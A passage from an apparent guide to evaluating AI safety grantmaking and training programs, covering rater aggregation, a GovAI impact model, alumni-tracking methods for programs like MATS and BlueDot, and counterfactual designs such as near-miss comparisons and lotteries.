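Sempere combined estimates with the geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root, and negative answers caused serious problems. If four raters value a grant at 27, 3, −1 and −1, the product is 81 and its fourth root is 3, the same result as if the last two raters had said +1. If only one of those two says −1 and the other says +1, the product is −81, which has no real fourth root.

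An ordinary average works with negative values and gives 7 in the first case, but nearly all of that comes from the rater who said 27. Rescaling each person's answers to add up to 100 can also give misleading results when some answers are negative. If someone values three grants at 10, 5 and −14, the total is 1, so the first grant's share is 1,000%.

Sempere's alternative was to pool the raters' whole distributions, which keeps the possibility of harm visible. But a reader found that the combined range for the fellowship went down to −73, although no individual rater had gone below −2.4. Publishing the individual answers next to any average seems safer, because readers can then see how many people thought a grant did harm.

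### When to model the path to impact instead

The experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, counting both the participants' time and Sempere's. At that rate, evaluating the 263 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in the year to March 2023 would take about 680 to 1,290 hours. A fund manager working ten hours a week had only 520 hours a year for all of their fund work. Small grants to little-known people might take longer to evaluate, because the raters in the experiment were already familiar with the grants they rated. Sempere hoped that practice could reduce the time to an hour per grant.

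He thinks quick relative estimates are good enough for low-level decisions and for finding disagreements. For important decisions, he recommends breaking the path to impact into steps and estimating each one. His example is estimating how much GovAI as an organization raised the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well.

| Step | Point estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI before 2030 | 12% | 1% to 30% |
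| If so, it happens in Britain | 30% | 10% to 50% |
| If so, DeepMind builds it | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| GovAI's addition to the chance that it goes well | 5 points | 0.1 to 10 points |

Sempere reports a reduction in existential risk of 0.081% from the point estimates and 0.52% from the ranges, but neither number follows from his inputs. The point estimates multiply to 0.162%. Getting 0.081% requires multiplying again by the 50% chance of a good outcome without GovAI, which the 5 points already take into account. The ranges give a mean of about 0.05%, so 0.52% looks like a misplaced decimal point. With both figures corrected, using ranges lowers the estimate by about two thirds instead of raising it sixfold, mainly because Sempere lowered his estimate for the last step from 5 points to a range with a mean under 3.

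GovAI still looks like a bargain, since Sempere cites an estimate that a 0.01% reduction in existential risk is worth $100 million to $1 billion, which would make a 0.05% reduction worth at least $500 million. But the result depends on the last step of the model, which Sempere based mostly on one promising sign, that Allan Dafoe of GovAI had become head of long-term strategy and governance at DeepMind. A reader thought the result too optimistic and said the model left out field-building, probably GovAI's most important route to impact. The model also estimates the value of the whole organization, so an evaluator would still have to work out what one grant of $429,770 added.

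The model's advantage is that people can dispute its estimate by redoing the multiplication or replacing the 12% with their own number, whereas nobody can check how a rater arrived at 71 points.

### Larger tests, and AI models as raters

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on later AI safety grants. The closest is *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, in which 50 people with experience in AI alignment valued things such as a new think tank or a journalist relative to one extra technical researcher. Readers complained that some items were too vague to value, especially improving US AI policy by "5 percentage points".

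Deep Funding, a project to fund open-source software used by the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has tested pairwise comparison with more people. *deepfunding jury analysis* (kronosapiens, 2025) covers 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors compared the same pair of core projects, they agreed on which was more valuable 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For a more varied set of projects, they agreed 89% of the time. Choosing among serious grant applicants is probably more like comparing the core projects.

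Jurors also gave large ratios. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account of a later version of the jury tool, reports that the median stated ratio was 5, but the median ratio in the values that best fit all the answers was only 1.8. It concludes that jurors exaggerate by a factor of about three. Some of the gap may come from disagreement, though, because if one juror says that A is 5 times as valuable as B and another says the opposite, the best fit is that A and B are equal. Gasquez writes in *Deep Funding* that the formula for combining answers has a very large effect on who gets paid, and that nobody has a process for checking whether the final values are right.

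AI models could make such comparisons much cheaper. The builder of Verdict tried simulating individual jurors, but the simulations tended to pick whichever option came first and to give round ratios like 5. The final tool instead shows human jurors an AI model's suggestion before they answer, which may help them but creates the same anchoring problem as Sempere's briefing.

*Announcing Manival* (Nottingham, 2025) presents a tool for AI safety grants that searches the web for information about a proposal and uses a language model to score it from 0 to 10. The tool rates proposals before they are funded, and the announcement includes no test of its accuracy. One user found that it had marked down an applicant for giving no information about the team, although the proposal had plenty.

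The best evidence on AI raters comes from their ratings of research papers. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro's ratings of 60 economics and social science papers with those of paid experts. On overall quality, the model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but its ratings were compressed toward the middle of the scale. This compression may not matter much for a typical paper, but it could hide a grant that was worth more than all the others combined.

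## Tracking what alumni of training programs do afterwards

The main output of a training program is the people it trains, so evaluating one starts with finding out what its participants did afterwards. Evaluators keep an alumni record, which lists everyone who took part and what each person was doing before the program and at one or more times after it. They have to decide who counts as an alumnus, when to check, what counts as working on AI safety, and whether to ask people or look them up. Two careful evaluators who make these choices differently can get very different percentages of the same group working on AI safety.

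In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were employed or interning in AI alignment or control (giving models the goals their designers intend, or limiting the damage if that fails), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Of all respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program, most often as a LessWrong post. Ryan Kidd of MATS said in 2026 that an updated impact analysis was in preparation, but it does not appear to have come out yet.

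### Who counts as an alumnus

MATS first reported that 7% of its alumni (five people) were working on AI capabilities, meaning on making AI more powerful, but later corrected this to 1.4% (one person). Two of the five had not finished the program by the report's cutoff, and two more had answered only in September 2024, too late for the data behind the other figures. MATS considered including the two late answers, which would give 3 of 74 (4.1%), but argued that this would mislead because several other alumni had also answered late. The correction seems fair, but evaluators can avoid having to make such choices by fixing the list of alumni and the closing date before reading any answers.

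The denominator matters more for courses with many dropouts. BlueDot Impact offered 342 people a place on its AI alignment course in 2022. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* uses all 342 as the denominator because BlueDot had no reliable record of who attended at the time. Counting everyone who got an offer stops a program from improving its success rate by leaving out people who lose interest. But some of the people counted as successes may have hardly attended.

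The same person can also attend one program twice or attend several programs. A commenter on LessWrong found that about 10% of each MATS cohort, on average, had done MATS before, so a record that counts places instead of people would count some jobs twice. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* covers 647 people from nine fellowships, and 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Clay found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, and a funder could count their later jobs twice, as with Apollo Research.

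### When to look

Hanna, the invented grantee, got her safety job seven months after her program ended. The program would record her as a failure if it checked on its alumni after six months, but as a success if it checked after a year.

A few months' difference in when a program checks on its alumni can change the measured results. *Our impact*, by Generation, a job-training charity unrelated to AI, reports that 73% of its graduates have a job three months after finishing and 83% after six months. If Generation checked on two equally good cohorts on the same day, one three months after graduation and the other six, the older cohort would look ten percentage points better.

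The effect is larger for outcomes that take longer than finding a job. MATS (2026) examined a later alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, as part of an analysis of how it selects fellows. The survey had 123 respondents, and the analysis breaks down the answers of 106 of them by cohort. The table below groups the cohorts by date.

| Latest MATS program attended | Respondents | Published since | Received funding since |
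|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 to summer 2024 | 43 | 79% | 77% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 21% |

The people in the last row had barely finished the program when the survey went out, and papers take time to write, so the decline across the rows is weak evidence that MATS got much worse. Older alumni who still answer surveys are also probably the ones who stayed in the field, which would make the first row look too good. The drop in funding between the first two rows could mean that more of the recent fellows went straight into jobs and didn't need a grant.

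The alumni survey results are probably too favorable, since engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply. MATS treats them as an upper bound, but they are not strictly one, because the analysis counts blank answers as "no", which lowers the figures.

The usual remedy is to check every cohort after the same intervals, for example at 6, 12 and 24 months. Kidd says the outcomes MATS cares about most, such as new organizations, leading roles and field-defining research, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear, so a single early check would miss much of them. Even with equal intervals, cohorts aren't fully comparable, because someone who finishes when safety teams are hiring will find a job faster than an equally good person who finishes during a hiring freeze.

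### What counts as working on AI safety

In the 2024 survey, the share is 49% without independent research and 78% with it. An independent researcher may have a year's grant and a mentor, or may be living on savings between job applications, and the survey's categories don't separate the two. Respondents in academia can also be hard to classify. One was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research begun at MATS. Another was a postdoctoral researcher on unrelated topics who still thought about alignment in the evenings and at weekends. Most evaluators would probably count the first and not the second, but they need a written rule for the many people in between.

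In the same survey, MATS reports that 64% accepted a job offer, but this is 64% of the people who had got past a first round of interviews and gave details, so it isn't a placement rate. Of the 72 respondents, 39 (54%) got past a first round, so at most 25 (35% of all respondents) accepted an offer this way. The 49% who were employed or interning is a better figure for most purposes, because people can also get work by founding an organization or through a mentor.

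A second fellowship is harder to classify. In Clay's data, 11.1% of people did another fellowship afterward. The share was 20.2% for ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, and 6.9% for MATS. Clay thought this was inefficient because none of the nine fellowships is meant to be much more senior than the others. Commenters disagreed. One compared it to a student doing several internships, and another pointed out that some people need six months of support to change careers instead of three. Both views are reasonable, but records should list further training separately, because otherwise a program can report a success when another program pays to train the same person.

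Classifying alumni takes judgement even when the category is clear. BlueDot Impact searched its students' LinkedIn pages, websites and blog posts for signs of work motivated by AI safety. Motives are difficult to see from outside, so someone who blogs about catastrophic risk may count as working on AI safety while a colleague with the same job and no blog does not. Clay had no formal definition and, when asked, said the classification was done by eye. Having two people classify every alumnus independently would at least show how often they disagree.

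Choosing the outcomes before seeing any results also helps. For an impact assessment it published in 2026, ML4Good fixed its outcome measures before it sent out its alumni survey. It had not fixed them before its bootcamps ran, so staff could already have known how some alumni were doing when they chose what to measure, but that is a smaller problem than choosing after reading the answers.

### Asking people

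A survey can record things that leave no public trace, such as unpaid research, a job that starts next month, or a decision to leave the field, but it covers only the people who answer.

The size of this problem can be calculated for the MATS survey. If its 72 respondents were 46% of those asked, MATS asked about 157 people and about 85 did not reply. Of the respondents, 56 were working on alignment. The true share is therefore between 36% (56 of 157), if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, and 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were. The same calculation works for the other results.

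| Outcome | Among the 72 who replied | If no non-respondent qualifies | If every non-respondent qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed or interning in alignment or control | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| The same, plus independent alignment research | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Published alignment research | 68% | 31% | 85% |

These bounds are so wide because they rest on no assumptions about the 85 people who did not respond. Those people almost certainly did not all leave the field, but anyone who did had less reason to fill in a survey about it, so the true share is probably below 78%. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, the share would be about 57%.

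MATS knew the survey was incomplete and told a reader that it was separately researching where each alumnus worked, which was usually public, and would share the results. The 75% that it now gives for all its pre-2026 alumni may come from this research. If 75% also held for the first four programs, about 62 of the 85 alumni who didn't respond (73%) would be working in the field, and the survey's 78% would have been nearly right. That is encouraging, but the 75% covers a larger group and uses a slightly different definition of the work.

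Programs can try to reduce non-response in advance, as ML4Good does by having participants agree, when they apply, to complete surveys after the bootcamp. In its 2026 assessment, ML4Good published the response rate, tried to extrapolate to the people who had not replied, and put its methodological caveats next to the headline figure. This is more than most programs do, since the audit of 17 programs found only two that published a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The assessment had no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to have one for its next cohort.

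### Looking people up

Clay's study used LinkedIn profiles instead of a survey. Clay went through the profiles of current participants and alumni by hand, then used AI tools and personal judgement to decide who worked in AI safety. About 80% did, most of them at nonprofits. Clay produced this figure quickly and calls it directional, not a conclusion.

The post is also newer than January 2024, the date given in the same audit. Clay found 218 MATS profiles and expected to have missed at least half of all alumni, but MATS had supported only 213 people by April 2024, according to a talk abstract reproduced by Longterm Wiki. The figures therefore describe a later and larger group of fellows than the audit's date suggests.

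Looking people up avoids the problem of unanswered emails, but it also misses people. Clay could find only alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and estimates that these are between a third and a half of the total. If it is a third, there are about 1,940 alumni, of whom Clay found 647 and classified about 518 as working in AI safety. The true share working in the field could then be anywhere from 27%, if none of the missing alumni do, to 93%, if all of them do. If Clay found half of all alumni, the range is 40% to 90%. By this measure, the look-up of 647 people is no better than a survey of 72, because the width of the range depends on the share of alumni missing.

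A commenter compared Clay's 218 MATS profiles with the 446 alumni that MATS claimed, and suggested two reasons why people might be missing. Those who have left AI may drop the fellowship from their profiles because their new employers wouldn't recognise it, and senior people in AI safety may drop it to get fewer messages from strangers. The commenter thought the first reason more likely, in which case 80% is too high.

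Online information also goes out of date. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists one former fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, while her longer profile higher up the same page says she now works at Microsoft. Both jobs are in AI governance, so an evaluator would probably count her either way, but the two entries would put her in different categories of employer.

Collecting personal information on many people also raises questions of consent. Clay shares the raw data only on request, one person at a time. Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons, in which program participants and job applicants agree to have their information shared. If enough programs used it, evaluators could follow people across programs without searching for them.

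### Combining the two

Surveys and look-ups each miss some people the other finds, so it makes sense to do both. American colleges routinely combine them when reporting on their graduates, and publish a "knowledge rate", the share of graduates whose outcome they know from any source. Providence College's *Graduate First Destination Outcomes* gives a knowledge rate of 65%, or 192 of 294 graduates. The college learned 66 of these outcomes from survey responses and the other 126 from LinkedIn and similar sources. The survey alone would have given a knowledge rate of about 22%.

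A knowledge rate is more informative than a response rate because it shows how many people are missing after every attempt to find them, but the bounds still apply. Providence reports that 98% are employed or studying. If this is 98% of the 192 known cases, the figure for all 294 graduates is at least 64%.

BlueDot Impact's most detailed public account of its results covers its 2022 course. From application forms, it estimated that 18 of the 342 people (5%) were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. It then searched for everyone online and sent a survey in January 2024, and concluded that 123 people (36%, though BlueDot Impact gives 37%) were now working on AI safety roughly full-time.

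The starting figure makes this much more useful than a placement rate alone, because readers can exclude the 18 people who already worked in the field. The two figures aren't quite comparable, however, because the 18 comes from people's applications and the 123 from a wider search two years later, which may have found kinds of work that the form missed. BlueDot Impact also treats the difference of 105 as the number of newcomers, which assumes that none of the original 18 had left the field. It is also unclear how much the course contributed to those 105 careers, since 85 of those people already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied.

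An evaluator with little time can get much of the benefit of following up everyone who did not reply by following up a random sample of them. Suppose MATS had picked 30 of its 85 non-respondents at random, searched hard for each, and found that 18 (60%) were working on alignment. The best estimate would then be 51 of the 85, or 68% of all 157 alumni once respondents are included. Allowing for sampling error, the range would be roughly 60% to 76%, compared with 36% to 90% without the follow-up. This only works if the evaluator finds nearly all of the 30, so it is better to pursue a small sample with phone calls and messages to former mentors than to send all 85 another email.

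### What the headline rates leave undefined

Most applicants and donors see a single percentage on a website rather than a record of this kind. BlueDot Impact says on its website that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". The claim includes a time period, which many do not, but it doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the figure covers.

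BlueDot Impact has more than 10,000 alumni, so if 25% of them all found impactful roles within six months, that would be over 2,500 people. According to the same page, only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. Either BlueDot Impact's alumni make up a very large part of the field, or the 25% covers only some graduates or includes jobs outside AI safety, which it may well do because the organization also teaches biosecurity.

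In a 2025 job advertisement, BlueDot Impact said that it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 of them (20%) now worked in "high-impact jobs". This could be consistent with the 25% on its website. The website figure covers people who found such a job within six months, some of whom may have left since, while the advertisement's figure covers people in such jobs at one moment. "Trained" may also include people who never finished a course. But readers can't tell from the two numbers whether the courses had become better or worse at getting people jobs.

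LASR Labs, a research program that takes 12 to 16 people at a time, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni "have gone on to work in AI safety/security". That would include someone who spent four months at a safety organization and then left for a bank. For any given cohort, a rate like this can rise over time but never fall, unlike the share who work in the field now. The posts also omit the number of alumni behind the figure, which may be a few dozen given the small cohorts.

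Talos, a fellowship in AI governance, reports a rate of 70%, or 58 of 83 alumni. Publishing the count is an improvement, because readers can work out that each person accounts for 1.2 percentage points and that reclassifying ten borderline cases would lower the rate to 58%. But they can't see how Talos decided which alumni to count. The figure appears in an appeal for donations, and neither Talos nor LASR Labs has published an impact report that explains its method.

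The figure of around 80 full-time placements from Kairos is hard to judge without knowing how many people went through its programs.

ERA is more cautious and gives no placement rate. It has supported more than 200 fellows and lists 27 who work on risks from advanced AI, but it presents them as a selection. When it published a similar list in 2023, ERA wrote that the list was not meant as proof of impact and that it might publish the results of an ongoing internal evaluation. The current list shows that some fellows reached serious jobs, but it can't be used to calculate a placement rate because ERA chose whom to include.

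### Jobs at AI companies

Some alumni join the companies that build the most advanced AI, and evaluators disagree about whether to count this as a success. In the 2024 survey, people on safety teams at these companies generally chose "alignment/control" as their category, and a few chose capabilities as well. A reader asked MATS what share of alumni worked at the companies in any role, but readers couldn't work this out from the published categories.

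When a commenter asked, Clay said that about 4.5% of the people in the dataset, or around 30, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The commenter wanted more detail, including which companies they worked for, because a program's overall effect could depend on it.

The 2025 survey doesn't settle the matter for MATS because its employer figures are too inconsistent to use. Across the cohorts in the analysis, 101 of the 106 respondents worked at an AI safety organization and 86 at a frontier lab (one of the leading AI companies), so at least 81 must be in both groups. That could happen if the analysis counted the companies as safety organizations. But its table shows at least 83% of respondents at safety organizations in every cohort, while its written summary gives a range from 50% to a little over 80%. Some answers are probably in the wrong category.

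People would disagree about the total even with perfect data. In a hypothetical program with 100 alumni, 45 might work at nonprofits, universities and government bodies, 30 on safety teams at AI companies, and 5 in other jobs at those companies, while 20 have left the field.

- An evaluator who thinks that company safety teams reduce risk counts 75 good placements.
- One who thinks that these teams make little difference counts 45.
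- One who thinks that anyone working at these companies speeds up dangerous technology, and does as much harm as a good placement does good, subtracts 35 from 45 and gets 10.

Both views have some merit. One MATS alumnus who was about to join Anthropic planned to do alignment research that could inform safety policies there and at other companies, and such work may be hard to do from outside a company. But Hanna's job on a company's safety team would look the same in an alumni record whether her check kept a dangerous model out of use or her team spent its time improving the product.

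Evaluators can publish without resolving this dispute by reporting how many alumni work at each type of employer, with safety teams at AI companies counted separately from other jobs there. Readers can then decide which jobs to count. Evaluators who report only a single figure for people "working in AI safety" make that decision for readers, usually without telling them.

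## Estimating what would have happened without the program

An alumni record shows where people went after a program, but to measure the program's effect, an evaluator also has to estimate where they would have gone without it. In the 2026 audit of 17 programs, Thomas-Walters found that none had published a comparison of its alumni with rejected applicants, a matched group, a randomly selected group or anyone else. Programs that mentioned the counterfactual had only asked participants about it. No program had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began, two put caveats next to their headline figure, and one gave a full cost per outcome.

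Thomas-Walters points out that these programs score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they already have most of what they need to compare accepted and rejected applicants. No AI safety program appears to have published such a comparison since the audit.

### From 80 placements to 12

Suppose a program reports that 80 of its alumni work in AI safety. If half of them would have entered the field anyway, that leaves 40. If employers could have filled 70% of those 40 posts equally well with someone else, the program enlarged the field by 12 people.

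For a real program, both percentages are guesses. The table shows how many of the 80 remain under other guesses.

| Would have entered anyway | 50% of remaining posts filled equally well | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28 | 17 | 6 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| 70% | 12 | 7 | 2 |

The calculation slightly understates a program's effect. If an alumnus gets a job over an equally good runner-up, the runner-up may take another safety job that would otherwise have stayed empty, in which case the field still gains someone. Alumni who start organizations create new jobs instead of taking existing ones. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of getting people into the field sooner.

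Evaluators know very little about the second percentage. Thomas-Walters found only one organization that had come close to addressing it, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate. This is useful, but those employers might still have found someone just as good.

The right figure probably depends on seniority. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek describes a shortage of senior people and estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026. If she is right, 70% may be too low for junior research posts and too high for senior ones. She also warns that many sources on hiring are outdated or unreliable.

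Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this person had not applied. A program could send this short survey to every employer that hires its alumni. Data on how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them would also help. The methods below deal almost entirely with the first percentage, so even a perfect result from one of them would only lower the invented program's figure from 80 to 40.

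### Asking the alumni

The cheapest method is to ask alumni what would have happened without the program. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise. Of the 72 respondents, 49 (68%) had published anything, and the 78% presumably refers to them. That would be about 38 people, or 53% of all respondents.

MATS does not say how many of the 38 answered "possibly" and how many answered "probably". If "possibly" means a 25% chance that the work would not have existed without the program and "probably" means 75%, the program was responsible for the publications of between 10 and 29 people, depending on the split. MATS also asked about speed and quality, and 10% said the program brought their publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it made the work much better.

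Some answers are hard to interpret. The founder of PRISM Eval, an AI safety organization, said both that MATS had sped up its founding by more than six months and that possibly no version of it would have existed without MATS. Someone who had organized two conferences said that they probably would not have happened without MATS, but also that MATS had sped them up by less than six months and by more than six months. Perhaps the answers were about different conferences. But nobody can check them, because they are about what would have happened without MATS.

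Asking alumni what would have happened without the program assumes that they can estimate this and will report it without flattering the program. Both assumptions are doubtful, because alumni cannot see what happened to similar people who did not take part, and they tend to like a program that helped them.

Thomas-Walters thinks the most significant finding in the MATS survey may be that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. People that motivated might well have entered the field anyway, in which case MATS may be measuring its skill at selection instead of its effect. But the same answer could mean that they valued the mentoring enough to give up that money for it. It shows that the stipend made little difference to these people, but not whether the program did.

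Surveys are better at showing how a program helps. When MATS asked alumni in its 2025 survey how the program had affected their outcomes, increased skill was the most common answer (32 people), but 30 named a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills make someone better at the job, but a resume line or a reference may only move them ahead of another candidate, in which case the second percentage in the invented example should be high.

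Alumni can also report harm that would not show up in a count of placements. One said they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better. Another said the program had made them feel out of place and slowed their involvement in the field.

### Judging each case

An evaluator can also make the judgement instead of the alumnus. For each person, or for a random sample, the evaluator reads the original application, finds out which other jobs and programs the person had applied to, talks to the mentor and the employer, and then estimates the chance that the person would have been in the field by a given date without the program. The estimate for Hanna might be 70% within two years if, before her program, she had already reached the final interview for a safety job, but 5% if she had never heard of AI safety.

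This avoids bias from the alumni's wish to be kind to the program, but it assumes that the evaluator knows how often people like Hanna succeed without help. Fodor and Tidmarsh, who evaluated a conference in 2024, considered tracing the histories of people in high-impact jobs and interviewing their friends. An objection in the discussion of their results was that the answers would depend on huge assumptions about how much conferences already achieve.

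An evaluator can test such judgements by making them about rejected applicants too. The evaluator reads 100 old applications without knowing the applicants' outcomes, estimates each applicant's chance of succeeding without the program, and then looks up what happened to those who were rejected. If only 40% of the rejected applicants given a 70% chance succeeded, the estimates for alumni are probably too high as well, and the program made more difference than the evaluator thought.

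### Comparing attendees with people who stayed at home

Fodor and Tidmarsh were on the committee of EAGxAustralia 2023, a conference for people interested in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. They surveyed attendees shortly before the conference and again six months later. They put the same questions to people who did not attend, mostly from the movement's Australian mailing list and Facebook groups. The analysis covered 78 people, 38 of whom had attended.

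Their design, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among non-attendees from the change among attendees over the same period. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the conference. That assumption is uncertain here because the groups were quite different. Attendees began with an average of 12.9 friends in the movement, compared with 4.9 for non-attendees, and Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect that attendees were younger.

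Of 20 numerical measures, only donations showed a significant difference. Attendees gave A$43 more than before and non-attendees gave A$1,263 less, a gap of A$1,306. But the Australian financial year ends in June, and people who donate once a year just before then would have reported a large gift in the first survey and nothing in the second. Without the likely annual donors, the gap fell to A$341 and was no longer significant.

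Yet when organizers ask them directly, attendees say these conferences have sizable effects. Fodor and Tidmarsh think direct questions probably overestimate the effect and that their own method underestimates it, because that method covers only the outcomes they chose in advance.

The sample was also small. A researcher who commented on the study estimated that it had a 22.8% chance of detecting a true difference of about 0.2 points on its scales, and thought that raising this chance, known as statistical power, to 80% would take around 200 people in each group. A difference of that size would matter, because it could mean that one attendee in five moved up a level, for example from having last done something for the cause weeks ago to having done it within the past week.

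A member of the team that supports these conferences welcomed the result but did not expect it to change their strategy. They mainly want attendees to find new jobs and collaborators, and think much of the value comes from a few people. If one attendee in ten benefited in this way, the sample would include about four such people.

### Near-miss applicants

Rejected applicants are usually a better comparison group than people on a mailing list, because they also wanted to take part. Applicants who scored just below the cutoff are an even better comparison group.

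In pooled data from 14 science funding programs in Europe and North America, 26% of people who won an early-career grant later won further funding, compared with 15% of those who did not. Among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the overall 11-point gap arose because the winners were stronger to begin with. An AI safety program that compared its alumni with all of its rejected applicants could exaggerate its effect just as badly.

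MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort. About 600 reached the final stage, about 120 received offers and about 63 were waitlisted. The waitlist is an obvious place to find applicants who narrowly missed admission. Thomas-Walters proposes checking whether applicants work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. Both are usually visible online, so a survey isn't necessary. For evaluators who still want one, a commenter suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to respond, which would cost about $3,150 for this waitlist.

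The person classifying applicants' jobs should not know who was admitted. The program should publish its outcome measures and analysis plan before anyone sees the data. A commenter noted that otherwise a program could run the study privately and release it only if the results made the program look good. Applicants gave their information for an admission decision, so the program also needs their consent to use it in the study, or a documented legal basis for doing so.

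This comparison mainly assumes that the two groups were equally promising. If the program can pick out stronger applicants at all, the admitted group will be slightly better and the estimate slightly too high. This bias may be modest, because small differences in application scores predict little about later performance.

Some near-misses will also get into the program later or join a different one. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of about 2,200 applicants had applied before. If the evaluator drops these people, the comparison group loses some of its most determined members and the program looks more effective than it is. If the evaluator keeps them, the comparison measures the benefit of getting into this program now over the applicant's next best option. That is useful to a funder assessing one program, but the funder can learn little from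 it about what all the programs achieve together.

Competition for jobs can bias the comparison in the other direction, making the program look more effective than it was. Suppose Hanna and an applicant the program narrowly rejected apply for the same safety job, and Hanna gets it because of her fellowship. Comparing the two would credit the program with adding one person to the field. But without the program the rejected applicant would have had the job, so the number of people in the field would have been the same.

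### Regression discontinuity

A near-miss comparison uses only the people closest to the cutoff. A regression discontinuity design also uses people further away, and tries to adjust for differences in applicant strength. The evaluator plots the outcome against the application score, fits one line to the people below the cutoff and another to those above it, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. Suppose the share working in AI safety rises steadily with the score to 48% just below the cutoff, then jumps to 60% just above it. The estimated effect is 12 percentage points. The method assumes that nothing else changes at the cutoff and that staff have not raised favored applicants' scores to get them over it.

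Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, applied this approach to a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who had recently finished a PhD. The funder followed the evaluation scores strictly, so every winner had a higher score than every loser. Among the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition, 26% later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the two highest-ranked losers. Applicants at neighboring ranks elsewhere in the list showed no such gap, so ability is unlikely to explain the difference. Over eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in later funding, and 28% became full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

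However, the grant did not lead to more publications or citations, so it improved careers without visibly improving research. A training program could do the same, and a study that looked only at jobs would count it as a success.

Part of the gap came from losers giving up. Only 40% of narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of narrow winners. This is a problem for evaluations that use rejected applicants to estimate what would have happened without the program, because without it nobody would have been rejected. If rejection discourages people from pursuing AI safety, the comparison overstates the program's effect. A commenter on the EAGx study made a similar point about conferences, that missing an event your friends attend feels different from having no event to attend.

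Pooled data from 14 programs suggest that the Dutch effect was unusually large. The gap near the cutoff was about 2 percentage points in the pooled data, compared with 16 in the Netherlands. However, most of the funders in the pooled data had no strict cutoff, so the researchers had to estimate one.

The same data show why a comparison should include everyone who applied, even those who later left the field. Earlier research had found that narrowly rejected scientists who applied again went on to produce more highly cited work than the winners, as if failure had made them stronger. The researchers think it more likely that the rejected scientists who reapplied were mostly the good ones. An evaluator would make the same mistake by comparing only the work of alumni and near-misses who are now in AI safety.

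MATS has plenty of applicant scores, but its cutoffs don't suit this design very well. The top 600 applicants by composite score went on to the final stage. Research teams almost never ranked applicants near the bottom of that group, so people just above the cutoff rarely got in, and a study comparing them with people just below it would compare two groups that mostly did not attend. Some applicants also bypassed the cutoff. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* lists 133 who advanced through a team's recommendation, and another group in which 8 of 14 people who had failed the scoring stage were still ranked by a team.

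Each research team ranks its own applicants and makes the final decisions. An evaluator could treat each team as a small competition, measure how many ranks each applicant falls above or below that team's cutoff, and pool the teams, much as Bol and colleagues did. But mentors also choose people for their fit with a project, so two applicants with adjacent ranks may differ in ways the ranking doesn't capture.

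Comparing applicants just above and below a program's cutoff still works when the cutoff is a fixed standard. An ML4Good organizer objected that the program's cutoff isn't arbitrary, because it sometimes admits everyone who meets such a standard. But a standard set in advance is harder to bend for a favored applicant, and the organizer agreed that the 15th and 16th candidates usually differ very little.

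### Drawing lots

In a lottery, the program accepts its clear favorites, rejects clearly unsuitable applicants, and draws lots among those it cannot rank. Because the draw is random, the evaluator doesn't have to argue that its winners and losers were alike to begin with. The evaluator still has to assume that both groups stay equally easy to follow up and that most people remain in their assigned group.

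The closest precedent is *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions*, by Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work in animal protection. In the first study, the charity invited a random 68 of 134 applicants to a careers call of about an hour. In the second, it invited 161 of 321 applicants to an online course of about nine weeks. The rest got an email apologizing that the charity could not offer them the service. The charity registered both studies in advance and surveyed everyone after six months.

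People who received an invitation did better on most measures, including changes to their career plans, though their attitudes hardly changed. Another organization, Rethink Priorities, reanalyzed the data with different methods and found effects about as large, but none was statistically significant.

The main problem was that many people did not complete the second survey, and more of them were in the group that had received the apology. The charity had split people into two groups at random, but those who answered the second survey were no longer a random split. The charity also looked everyone up on LinkedIn, which avoids this problem, and the results were promising. But it did this only 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which is early for a career change.

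Animal Advocacy Careers also handled dropouts correctly. Only 42 of the 161 people it invited finished the course, but the analysis included everyone invited who had usable data. Including only the finishers would have compared the most persistent quarter of the invited group with the entire control group.

### How many people a study needs

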